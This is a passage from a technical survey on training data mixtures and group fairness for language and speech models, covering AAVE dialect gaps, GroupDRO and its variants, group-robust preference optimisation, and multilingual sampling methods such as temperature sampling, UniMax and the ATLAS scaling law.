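Another test compared gradients. The gradient for a text, g(x), describes how the loss on that text changes with each of the model's parameters. A small training step of size η on text x changes the loss on another text x′ by about

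$$-\eta\, g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

so the more similar the gradients, the more training on one text helps with the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems and 0.35 for the SAE and AAVE versions of the same problem. If the gradients are of similar size, training on SAE text should still help with AAVE, but less than it helps with other SAE text.

Predicting whether AAVE text would help more also requires the similarity between two unrelated AAVE problems. AAVE text would be much more useful for AAVE than SAE text is if that similarity were 0.57, but would have little advantage if it were 0.35. Deleting 15% of the characters from SAE problems also reduced their similarity to the originals to 0.36, so low similarity may reflect unfamiliar spelling more than anything specific to the dialect. Similarity also doesn't predict accuracy well. AAVE wording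 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while none of the character changes or translations that Yang tested lowered it by more than 1.2.

The last stage was reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers in both varieties. Eight scored one variety higher by a statistically significant margin, but it wasn't always the same variety. On average, the models scored SAE higher in programming problems and AAVE higher in logic and planning problems, and all these differences were small. When the models scored single tokens without context, tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts scored higher than those that appeared only in SAE. A consistent bias against AAVE in these reward models is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy gap, but the models wouldn't reliably correct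 it either.

Yang measured differences at every stage and concludes that the disadvantage builds up at each one. But Yang trained no language models, so the measurements can't show which differences cause the accuracy gap or whether more AAVE text would close it.

### Does a recognisable dialect need more data?

The bound does not imply that more AAVE data must help, even though models separate AAVE from SAE almost perfectly. A classifier with 99% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. (The two versions of each problem have the same answer, so this also holds on average within labels.) The bound then allows a group's accuracy to change by up to 196 points, which rules nothing out. At this distance, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mix is unimportant, but the actual change could still be zero.

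The correlations don't settle the question either, because Alloula and colleagues measured separation differently. They calculated the distance for each dimension of the representation and took the average. If a dialect shifts each of 256 independent, normally distributed dimensions by 0.3 standard deviations, the average distance is only 0.12, yet a classifier that uses all the dimensions can identify the dialect 99% of the time. Yang's 99% is therefore compatible with a low score on Alloula's measure.

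This also weakens their own estimates of the bound, most of which were below 0.25. The theorem requires the distance over all dimensions together, which can be much larger than the average over single dimensions. Small samples cause the opposite error, making the distance look too large. Even random halves of the 1,000-image skin-lesion test set had an average distance above 0.25.

The separation between dialects also depends on the model. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) compares how three Arabic language models represent the dialects of ten cities. The dialects spread out in patterns that partly follow geography, but they are closer together in ALLaM than in the other two models. A developer would therefore need to measure separation in the model they plan to fine-tune.

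A group can be recognisable without needing more data, as in chest X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Alloula and colleagues used one of the same datasets and found that changing the racial mix had almost no effect on diagnostic accuracy.

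*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains how both results can be true. A final layer can use only information that the representation contains, but it needn't use all of it. In the paper's example, a classifier identifies the colour of objects from two features. A different combination of those features perfectly reveals the objects' shape, which is irrelevant to colour. Similarly, a language model's hidden state could record that a maths problem is in AAVE without this affecting the answer.

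Yang's accuracy gaps are better evidence that dialect affects the answers, because the two versions of each problem have the same meaning. But the gaps don't show that more dialect examples would be the best remedy, since the model might improve as much from more maths problems in SAE.

### Answering questions and writing in a dialect

Alloula and colleagues studied tasks with two possible labels, where the group doesn't change which label is correct. A multiple-choice question in AAVE is fairly similar because the right option is the same in both varieties. Writing in AAVE is different because the right words depend on the variety. To say that someone usually works, a model might continue "she" with "be working" in AAVE and "usually works" in SAE. In next-word prediction, each possible word is a label, so adding dialect text changes how common each label is, while the theorem assumes those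 shares stay fixed. Dialect text could therefore teach a model to write in the dialect even if the model already represents the two varieties' meanings identically.

Arabic shows why the two abilities need separate tests. Language models often reply in Modern Standard Arabic to prompts in a dialect. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, tested whether this happens because the models convert dialects into the standard variety internally. They compared the models' representations of the same travel phrases in the standard variety and 25 dialects. The representations of different varieties overlapped heavily. When they were grouped into clusters, the clusters matched the varieties poorly, with average scores of about 0.1 for one model and about 0.2 for another on a scale from 0 to 1. But the dialects were no closer to the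 standard variety than to one another.

More dialect data may help models write in dialect, although this overlap would suggest little benefit if the latent separation hypothesis applied directly to writing. Sallouh and colleagues suggest that models may reply in the standard variety partly because standard text makes up a large share of their training data, a share that more dialect text would reduce. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Elshabrawy and colleagues, who made a model's representations of dialects more distinct from the standard during fine-tuning and improved its dialect writing. A model may therefore need this separation to write well in a dialect, as models seemed to need it to diagnose X-rays taken from different angles.

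A developer working with several dialects could use separation to choose which to investigate first, then directly test the effect of adding dialect data. The developer would fine-tune the same model separately on two datasets of equal size, say with 5% and 15% dialect text, and compare how well each version answers dialect speakers' questions and writes in the dialect.

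## Should weights follow a group's size or its error?

Inverse-size weights stay the same throughout training, even if the model already performs well on the group they favour. A developer can instead raise a group's weight while its loss is high. GroupDRO is the best-known method that does this, and most later work uses the algorithm from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

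### How GroupDRO works

GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss on group g, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when the worst group has all the weight. The right-hand side is more useful in practice, since the algorithm can adjust the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

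1. Calculate each group's average loss on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where η is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 on the standard variety and 2.0 on a dialect, and η is 0.1. The two weights of 0.5 become 0.553 and 0.611, and dividing by their sum gives 0.475 and 0.525. Suppose also that raising one model parameter by a small amount raises the standard loss and lowers the dialect loss by that same amount. With equal weights, the effects cancel and the parameter doesn't change. With the new weights, the slope of the weighted loss is 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the parameter by 0.005. The losses become 1.005 and 1.995. Ordinary training on data with 5% dialect would lower the parameter instead,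 giving losses of 0.91 and 2.09.

The changes accumulate, so if the gap stayed at 1.0, the dialect's weight would reach 73% after 10 rounds and 95% after 30. Its weight would start to fall if its loss dropped below the standard variety's.

GroupDRO can also be combined with oversampling. In an experiment on dialect content filters, Kim and colleagues used GroupDRO with a step size of 0.01 and batches that had the same expected number of examples from each group.

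### Does it beat inverse-size weights?

Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO with balanced sampling on three of the benchmarks described earlier. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
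| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The difference was largest on MultiNLI, where balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that balanced sampling emphasised the rarest group too much and the others too little. Idrissi and colleagues also found that GroupDRO did better on MultiNLI, but not on CivilComments.

Like fixed weights, GroupDRO has little effect once a network fits every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on MultiNLI, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, against 65.7% for ordinary training. With early stopping, it was 77.7% for GroupDRO and 66.0% for ordinary training.

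A group's size still matters because models overfit small groups more. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Training loss therefore understates how badly the model serves a small group. To correct this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 2, a group of 50 gets an extra 0.28 and a group of 950 an extra 0.06. On Waterbirds, this type of adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, small groups improved at the expense of larger ones, much as they can under inverse-size weights.

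### When a high loss can't be reduced

A group can have a high loss because its data are noisy or its task is harder. Suppose a developer has text in two dialects. The first consists of hastily typed messages, and its loss stays at 2.5 however long the model trains. The second has a loss of 2.0 that could fall to 1.2. With a step size of 0.01, the first dialect's weight grows 148-fold relative to the second's over 1,000 steps. Nearly all the training then goes to text that the model can't learn to predict any better.

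A better algorithm for the same objective wouldn't solve this. As long as the highest loss is 2.5, the objective has the same value whether the second dialect's loss is 2.4 or 1.2.

One fix is to subtract the loss a model could reasonably be expected to reach. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) did this in *DoReMi* to choose a pretraining mixture of 22 text sources, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. They trained a small reference model normally, then trained a second small model with GroupDRO, applied to the amount by which its loss exceeded the reference model's. The source weights, averaged over the second run, became the sampling proportions for a model about 30 times larger. Its accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. Using the second model's loss alone did not produce the same gains.

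Xie and colleagues also found that GroupDRO was better for choosing the data mixture than for training the final model. At one billion parameters, a model trained directly with GroupDRO did worse on all 22 sources than one trained the ordinary way, while a model trained on data resampled with the resulting weights did better on 19. They suspect the difference comes from weighting the loss rather than resampling, which would fit the evidence that upweighting makes training steps noisier.

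Later tests of DoReMi were less favourable. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that DoReMi's published weights gave 0.7% higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the default mixture. In *Aioli* (2024), DoReMi did better than simple stratified sampling on three sets of sources, by 0.2 to 0.4 perplexity points, and worse on three others, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perplexity of 4.13 for uniform sampling, 3.30 for DoReMi and 3.10 for a method based on current losses.

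Subtracting a reference model's loss can underweight a dialect if the reference model saw little dialect text. Suppose the reference model's loss is 3.0 on the dialect and 2.0 on the standard variety, and the second model's losses are 3.1 and 2.2. The excess is 0.1 for the dialect and 0.2 for the standard variety, so the standard variety gains weight. More dialect training might have reduced the dialect loss to 2.3, but the subtraction counts the reference model's lack of data as unavoidable difficulty. A reference model fine-tuned on the dialect would be a better baseline.

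### Repairs for speech recognition

A raw loss can be misleading in speech recognition. Many systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss for learning to transcribe audio without knowing when each character occurs. CTC loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that GroupDRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, although the model transcribed Spanish better than most of the other languages.

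They made two changes. Each batch contains one language and about the same total duration of audio, which makes the losses more comparable. They also replaced the multiplier $e^{\eta L_g}$ with

$$e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}$$

where α is a positive constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains less from the same loss. If two groups have constant losses of 2 and 1, GroupDRO eventually gives the first all the weight. With α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3. This doesn't identify which part of a loss is unavoidable, but it stops one group from taking all the training.

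The researchers tested this on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training audio and ten minutes of test audio per language. The table gives character error rates for XLS-R, one of the two pretrained models they fine-tuned. Each cell shows the worst language's error rate, then the average over all six languages. Error rates can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.

| Worst language under ordinary training | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | CTC-DRO |
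|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 64.9%, 25.2% | 78.4%, 30.0% | 57.6%, 22.5% |
| Cantonese | 68.8%, 19.0% | 58.8%, 21.6% | 45.0%, 15.8% |
| Khmer | 33.2%, 17.0% | 38.0%, 25.1% | 32.2%, 17.7% |
| Urdu | 29.7%, 14.6% | 25.6%, 18.6% | 24.2%, 13.7% |
| Japanese | 114.8%, 29.9% | 92.9%, 36.8% | 71.5%, 23.8% |

Every language had the same amount of training audio, so inverse-size weights based on hours would have changed nothing. The improvement came from adjusting the weights according to the loss. Across 14 comparisons, including those with the other model and two larger, unbalanced datasets, CTC-DRO always reduced the worst language's error and had the lowest average error in 13. GroupDRO increased the average error in all 14 and the worst language's error in seven. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by worst-language error on development data, which may give these methods a slight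 advantage over ordinary training.

The smoother update mattered more than the matched batches. In the Japanese set, XLS-R's worst error rose from 71.5% to 194.2% without the smoother update, and to 115.2% without the matched batches.

Unmodified GroupDRO can work in speech recognition. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports that it narrowed the performance gap between English accents more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Combining several fairness objectives worked better than using any one of them alone.

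Another way to limit the weights is to penalise departures from equal weighting. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group weights and equal weights. For given losses, the best weights are proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. If two groups' losses stay at 2.0 and 1.0 and λ = 1, the first group gets 73% of the weight, however long training lasts. A larger λ brings the weights closer to equality.

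The researchers pretrained a model on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages, then fine-tuned it separately for each language. Their groups were four random "codebooks", not languages or speakers, and each codebook turned the same audio into a different set of prediction targets. Without the penalty, all the weight went to one codebook, even though its loss was less than 2% above the lowest.

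| Weights on the codebooks | Average word error | Portuguese word error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| GroupDRO, no penalty | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| λ = 0.5 | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| λ = 1 | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| λ = 1.5 | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Portuguese had the least data and the highest error, and it improved most. But none of the study's methods gave Portuguese extra weight, so the study supports the penalty without showing how it would affect an underserved group of speakers.

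### When groups prefer different answers

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. User groups can disagree about which answer is better, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that training on a single average of their preferences systematically disadvantages minorities.

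Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied GroupDRO to this stage. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, as others do the unrelated group relative policy optimisation.) One version minimises

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{D_g}\left[-\log \sigma(\beta h)\right]$$

where $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group g, σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and h measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The prompt includes the user's group, so the model can learn different answers for different groups.

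They compared this with inverse-size weights in a simulation with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, both methods reduced the worst group's loss by fairly similar amounts. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting was identical to ordinary training, while the robust method still helped. The robust method's advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

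Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method increased the weight of the two countries with the worst results and improved the worst country's accuracy. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, those two were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so inverse-size weights would have given each of its examples the least weight.

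However, a method that weights groups by error needs enough data to measure that error reliably. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model to predict each group's preferences, then improves the result for the group with the lowest predicted reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this method on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. The method served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and approached parity only when that share was about 20%. The paper's alternative learns features from all groups' comparisons and learns only the final weights separately for each group. It won up to 20% more often in comparisons with MaxMin-RLHF.

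Training only for the worst group at each step can also waste information from the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group some weight, with more for those whose past scores were low. If two groups had past scores of 0.8 and 0.7 out of 1, their weights would be 27% and 73%. On a task of matching the spread of opinion in different countries, all three models tested had higher average and worst-country scores with this method than with training only for the worst country. On a task of ranking answers for US demographic groups, one model's worst-group score was slightly higher with worst-group training than with *APPA*'s weights (0.294 against 0.285), but its average score was much lower (0.434 against 0.499). The scores measure agreement with another model's predictions of each group's opinions, so errors in those predictions affect the scores.

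### Average benefit, the worst-off group or equality?

Better algorithms don't settle what the weights should achieve. Suppose 5% of users speak a dialect and a developer can choose between three models.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Dialect accuracy | Average over users | Average over groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 94.0% | 85% | 20 points |
| B | 92% | 82% | 91.5% | 87% | 10 points |
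| C | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80% | 0 points |

Model A is best for the average user, B is best for the worst-off group, and C is the most equal. Inverse-size weighting optimizes the average over groups, and B also scores highest on that measure. But a model with accuracies of 99% and 77% would have a higher average over groups than B and be less accurate for dialect speakers.

The case for A is that every wrong answer counts equally, whoever receives it. Over 1,000 questions from typical users, replacing A with B would prevent 3.5 errors for dialect speakers and cause 28.5 for everyone else. B would have a lower average error rate only if dialect speakers made up more than 30% of users.

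The case for B is that maximising an average gives small groups little protection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that maximising average benefit can leave a group's requirements unmet even when the budget was large enough to meet everyone's. Mukherjee and colleagues trace the alternative, maximising the lowest group's benefit, to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. Applied strictly, though, that principle would justify a nine-point loss for standard speakers in exchange for a one-point gain for dialect speakers, as long as standard speakers remained better off.

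Equality matters most when the groups compete. If a model marks exams for a limited number of university places, dialect speakers can lose places because it marks others more accurately, even if it marks dialect speakers fairly accurately. For an assistant that answers questions, C is hard to defend, since both groups get more wrong answers than with B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. GroupDRO doesn't reward levelling down, because making the better-served group worse off doesn't reduce the highest loss. But it doesn't protect that group either until its loss becomes the highest.

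Developers can also choose a compromise between average and worst-group performance. Ramesh and colleagues describe a parameter that trades one against the other, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* has one that moves from maximising the average towards maximising the minimum. Such a setting determines how much benefit to one group justifies a given loss to another.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different compromise, in which each group influences the model's answers in proportion to its share of the population. It estimates those shares from the comparisons, without group labels. In the earlier example of "tabling" a proposal, a model that gave the American meaning 90% of the time and the British meaning 10% of the time would be right for 82% of users, compared with 90% if it always gave the American meaning.

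The conflict shrinks if the model can identify the user's group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for this case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It compares each group's benefit with the benefit of the best fixed mixture of answers for that group, so a group with low scores doesn't get more weight merely because its members are hard to please. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture would have provided, on average, 1.08 times the benefit of their method and 1.28 times the benefit of a method that ignored groups. Their method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use.

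## What does multilingual pretraining show about the trade-off?

Multilingual pretraining is the largest available test of inverse-proportion sampling and its milder versions. Developers routinely oversample languages with little web text because the amount varies so much between languages, and researchers can measure a model's loss on new text in each language separately. According to Chung and colleagues, English has about 9.7 trillion characters in the web corpus mC4, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba. In MultiNLI, one of the classifier benchmarks, the largest group is only 44 times the size of the smallest.

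### Temperature sampling in practice

Suppose a developer has 90 billion tokens of text in one language, 9 billion in a second and 1 billion in a third, and trains a model on 100 billion tokens in total. The table shows how many billions of tokens come from each language at three temperatures. mBERT and mT5 used the two higher temperatures.

| τ | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Passes through the smallest |
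|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.43 | 80.5 | 16.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.33 | 56.8 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

At τ = 3.33, the largest language loses over a third of its training text, and the model trains on every text in the smallest language about 15 times. Training for twice as long would raise that to 29 times.

Real corpora are much more uneven. At τ = 3.33, a model trained on mC4 gets about 31 times as much English as Yoruba, but each Yoruba text appears about 3,000 times as often as an English one. Chung and colleagues calculate that training on a trillion tokens would repeat text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. They point out that a single temperature controls the whole distribution, so there may be no value that balances the large and medium languages well without repeating the smallest ones too often.

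Larger models are more vulnerable to this repetition. When Chung and colleagues oversampled Yoruba heavily in models of three sizes, the largest clearly overfitted, the middle one overfitted slightly and the smallest showed no obvious overfitting. In a longer run, the smallest overfitted too, after about 300,000 steps. Earlier studies of temperature used smaller models or shorter runs, so the problem may not have appeared in them. Extra capacity therefore reduces the competition a small language faces from other languages, but also makes its few texts easier to memorise.

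### Capping the repeats

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to spread the training budget as evenly as possible without repeating any language more than N times. It takes the languages in order of size, starting with the smallest, and does the following for each:

1. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
2. If that share would require more than N passes through the language's text, allocate exactly N passes. Otherwise, allocate the equal share.
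3. Subtract the allocation from the budget and move on to the next language.

In the example with three languages and N = 4, an equal share would be 33.3 billion tokens. The smallest language has 1 billion, so it is capped at 4 billion. The other two would then get 48 billion each, but the middle language reaches its cap at 36 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 60 billion. With N = 6, the smallest gets 6 billion and the other two get 47 billion each.

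UniMax repeats the smallest languages' data less than a high temperature does, but it can leave the largest languages with less training. With N = 6, the largest language in the example gets 47 billion tokens, compared with 57 billion at τ = 3.33, and most of the difference goes to the middle language. mC4 has 70 times as much English as Chinese. mT5's temperature gives English 3.4 times as much training as Chinese, while UniMax gives them equal amounts if Chinese doesn't reach its cap.

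In Chung and colleagues' experiments, UniMax did better than temperature sampling on TyDi QA, a test for which native speakers of each language wrote the questions. The advantage persisted in larger models.

A cap on repetition still leaves very small languages with very little text. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, used a modified UniMax with a cap of six passes to adapt English models to 12 other languages. They chose a low cap because earlier research had found that the benefit of repetition falls quickly after about four passes. Their corpus had 64.2 billion tokens of Swedish and 75 million of Northern Sámi, a ratio of 857 to one. With one pass through the Swedish and six through the Northern Sámi, the ratio was still 143 to one. For most of the languages, models adapted to one language at a time outperformed the multilingual models on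 grammar tests. Northern Sámi, which had the least text, benefited most consistently from multilingual training.

### What the larger languages lose

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) directly compares these methods. Before training Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a special focus on Russian, its developers tested four sampling methods on Wikipedia text. They trained each test model on nearly 50 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

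| Language | Amount of text | Proportional | τ = 1.43 | τ = 3.33 | UniMax (N = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | High | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | High | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | High | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | Medium | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| Telugu | Low | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

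Raising the temperature helped the three smaller languages and hurt the four larger ones, as the theory predicts. But the mild correction had a much better ratio of benefit to harm. At τ = 1.43, Telugu perplexity fell by 8% and English perplexity rose by 1.4%, compared with 17% and 14% at τ = 3.33. Rolf and colleagues' fitted exponents also imply that the best temperature for overall risk lies in a range that includes 1.43.

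The mild correction does better even if all seven languages count equally. Loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by an average of 0.012 across the seven languages at τ = 1.43 and by 0.005 at τ = 3.33. The comparison is rough because a token holds different amounts of text in different languages.

UniMax did worse than τ = 3.33 in all seven languages. The Gamayun team write that UniMax improved low-resource languages, but Telugu's perplexity was 3.87 with UniMax and 3.86 with proportional sampling. This may be because training on 50 billion tokens already meant several passes through Wikipedia, so UniMax's cap of six passes gave Telugu little more training than proportional sampling did. The comparison therefore isn't good evidence against UniMax on a corpus large enough that most text appears once.

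The team chose proportional sampling for the final model because they cared most about English and Russian. Someone building a model for Telugu speakers could reasonably use the same table to choose τ = 3.33.

### When other languages do little harm

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan and colleagues found much less conflict between languages. In one experiment, they trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the data, then rose. When they held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, the loss hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data.

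In another experiment, they gave English 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. The table shows the results for English in the larger model.

| Languages | Loss, proportional | Loss, τ = 3.3 | Benchmark score, proportional | Benchmark score, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
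| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Adding 375 languages had no effect on English loss with proportional sampling, but raised it by 0.032 (a 3% rise in perplexity) with temperature sampling.

The difference in the studies' designs helps reconcile their results. In the Gamayun test, a higher temperature took text away from English. Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of English fixed in their experiment, so English could suffer only from sharing the model with other languages. The results suggest that much of the harm to large languages comes from losing training text, which a developer can avoid by training for longer.

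Proportional sampling also made the 400-language test easy to pass. The 300 smallest languages together received only about 0.1 billion of the 60 billion non-English tokens, too little to compete much with the other languages. At τ = 3.3, they received about 16.6 billion, and the 25 largest non-English languages kept only 22 billion of their original 60 billion. Average loss on those large languages rose by up to about 0.1. Loss rose less when the researchers kept the large languages' text fixed and added the new languages on top.

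The experiment also started with 25 languages, so it doesn't measure how much performance a model loses in going from one language to 25. The Gamayun team found that adding languages can make a model worse at English. They trained two models with 750 million parameters on the same amount of English, but also trained one of them on three other languages. The multilingual model had higher English perplexity.

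The benchmark scores are harder to explain. With 25 languages, English scored about seven points lower under temperature sampling than under proportional sampling. The gap was well outside the margin of error, even though both models were trained on the same amount of English and had almost the same English loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under proportional sampling. But if that were the whole explanation, English loss should also have been lower under proportional sampling.

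Both teams think data quality matters. Foroutan and colleagues attribute part of the harm from temperature sampling to the repetition of noisy text in the smallest languages. When the Gamayun team mixed English with increasing amounts of Russian from mC4, the loss on Russian fell steadily. Adding Chinese beyond a certain point barely helped Chinese, and it hurt English more than adding Russian did. The team suspect that mC4's Chinese text is of lower quality, although Chinese is also less similar to English than Russian is.

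The studies disagree more about whether the order of training matters. The Gamayun team trained one model with 37% English at first and about 70% later, and another with over 70% throughout. The first model caught up on English benchmarks and stayed ahead in other languages. Li and colleagues' results for Swahili similarly favoured strong oversampling early in training. Foroutan and colleagues found that changing the order had no lasting benefit for other languages, but their schedules began with English or a few other large languages rather than a more balanced mix.

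### How much is a repeated text worth?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, combined repetition and transfer between languages in one scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. They carried out 774 training runs, using models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. For a model with N parameters, the loss on a target language is

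$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,b}}$$

where E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The effective data, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i c_i\, S(D_i) + c_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of training tokens in the target language, $D_i$ is the number in another language $i$, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the number in all remaining languages. The weight $c_i$ measures how much a token in language $i$ helps with the target language. (Longpre and colleagues write it as $\tau_i$.) If the target were Portuguese and Spanish had a weight of 0.1, ten Spanish tokens would help as much as one Portuguese token.

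The function S discounts repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens, then

$$S(D) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U \\ U\left[1 + \dfrac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U \end{cases}$$

Tokens count in full during the first pass. After that, each further token is worth $e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}$ of a new one, so repetition loses value faster when λ is larger. The text can't be worth more than U(1 + 1/λ) new tokens, however often it repeats.

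The table applies the formula to a language with 1 billion unique tokens, using two values of λ chosen for illustration.

| Passes | Effective tokens, λ = 0.1 | Effective tokens, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 3.5 (τ = 1.43) | 3.2 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 6 (UniMax, N = 6) | 4.9 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 14.7 (τ = 3.33) | 8.5 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Unlimited | 11.0 billion | 3.0 billion |

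The right cap depends on how quickly repetition becomes less useful. If λ is 0.5, going from 6 passes to 14.7 adds almost nothing for the small language but takes 8.7 billion tokens of training from the other languages. If λ is 0.1, the extra passes are worth 3.6 billion new tokens.

Chung and colleagues' results for Yoruba show that more repetition can make a model worse at the repeated language. The formula can't account for this because S never decreases, so it predicts that extra repetition is at worst useless.

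Longpre and colleagues tested the law on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for an earlier multilingual law. Without separate weights for individual languages, it explained only 66%, so predicting loss well requires knowing which other languages are in the mixture as well as how much text there is.

### Which languages help each other?

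To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained on equal amounts of two. Suppose a Portuguese model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. A model that splits its training equally between Portuguese and Spanish has seen the same amount of Portuguese after 84 billion. If it reaches the same loss at exactly that point, Spanish has neither helped nor harmed, and the transfer score is zero. If $D_1$ is the number of tokens the first model needs and $D_2$ the number the second needs, the score is

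$$\frac{2D_1 - D_2}{D_1}$$

Most pairs of languages interfered with each other to some extent. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. By the score's definition, the two-language model would need about 94 billion tokens for a same-script pair and 100 billion for a different-script pair, rather than 84 billion.

Closely related languages were an exception. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. The benefit also tended to be similar in both directions for pairs that shared both a script and a language family. The researchers measured transfer directly only among ten large languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. They estimated the other scores from the effects of fine-tuning a multilingual model on each language.

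Interference shrank in larger models, and scores for closely related languages rose modestly. The researchers also fitted a second law for models trained on equal amounts of text from K languages:

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^a} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\,b}}$$

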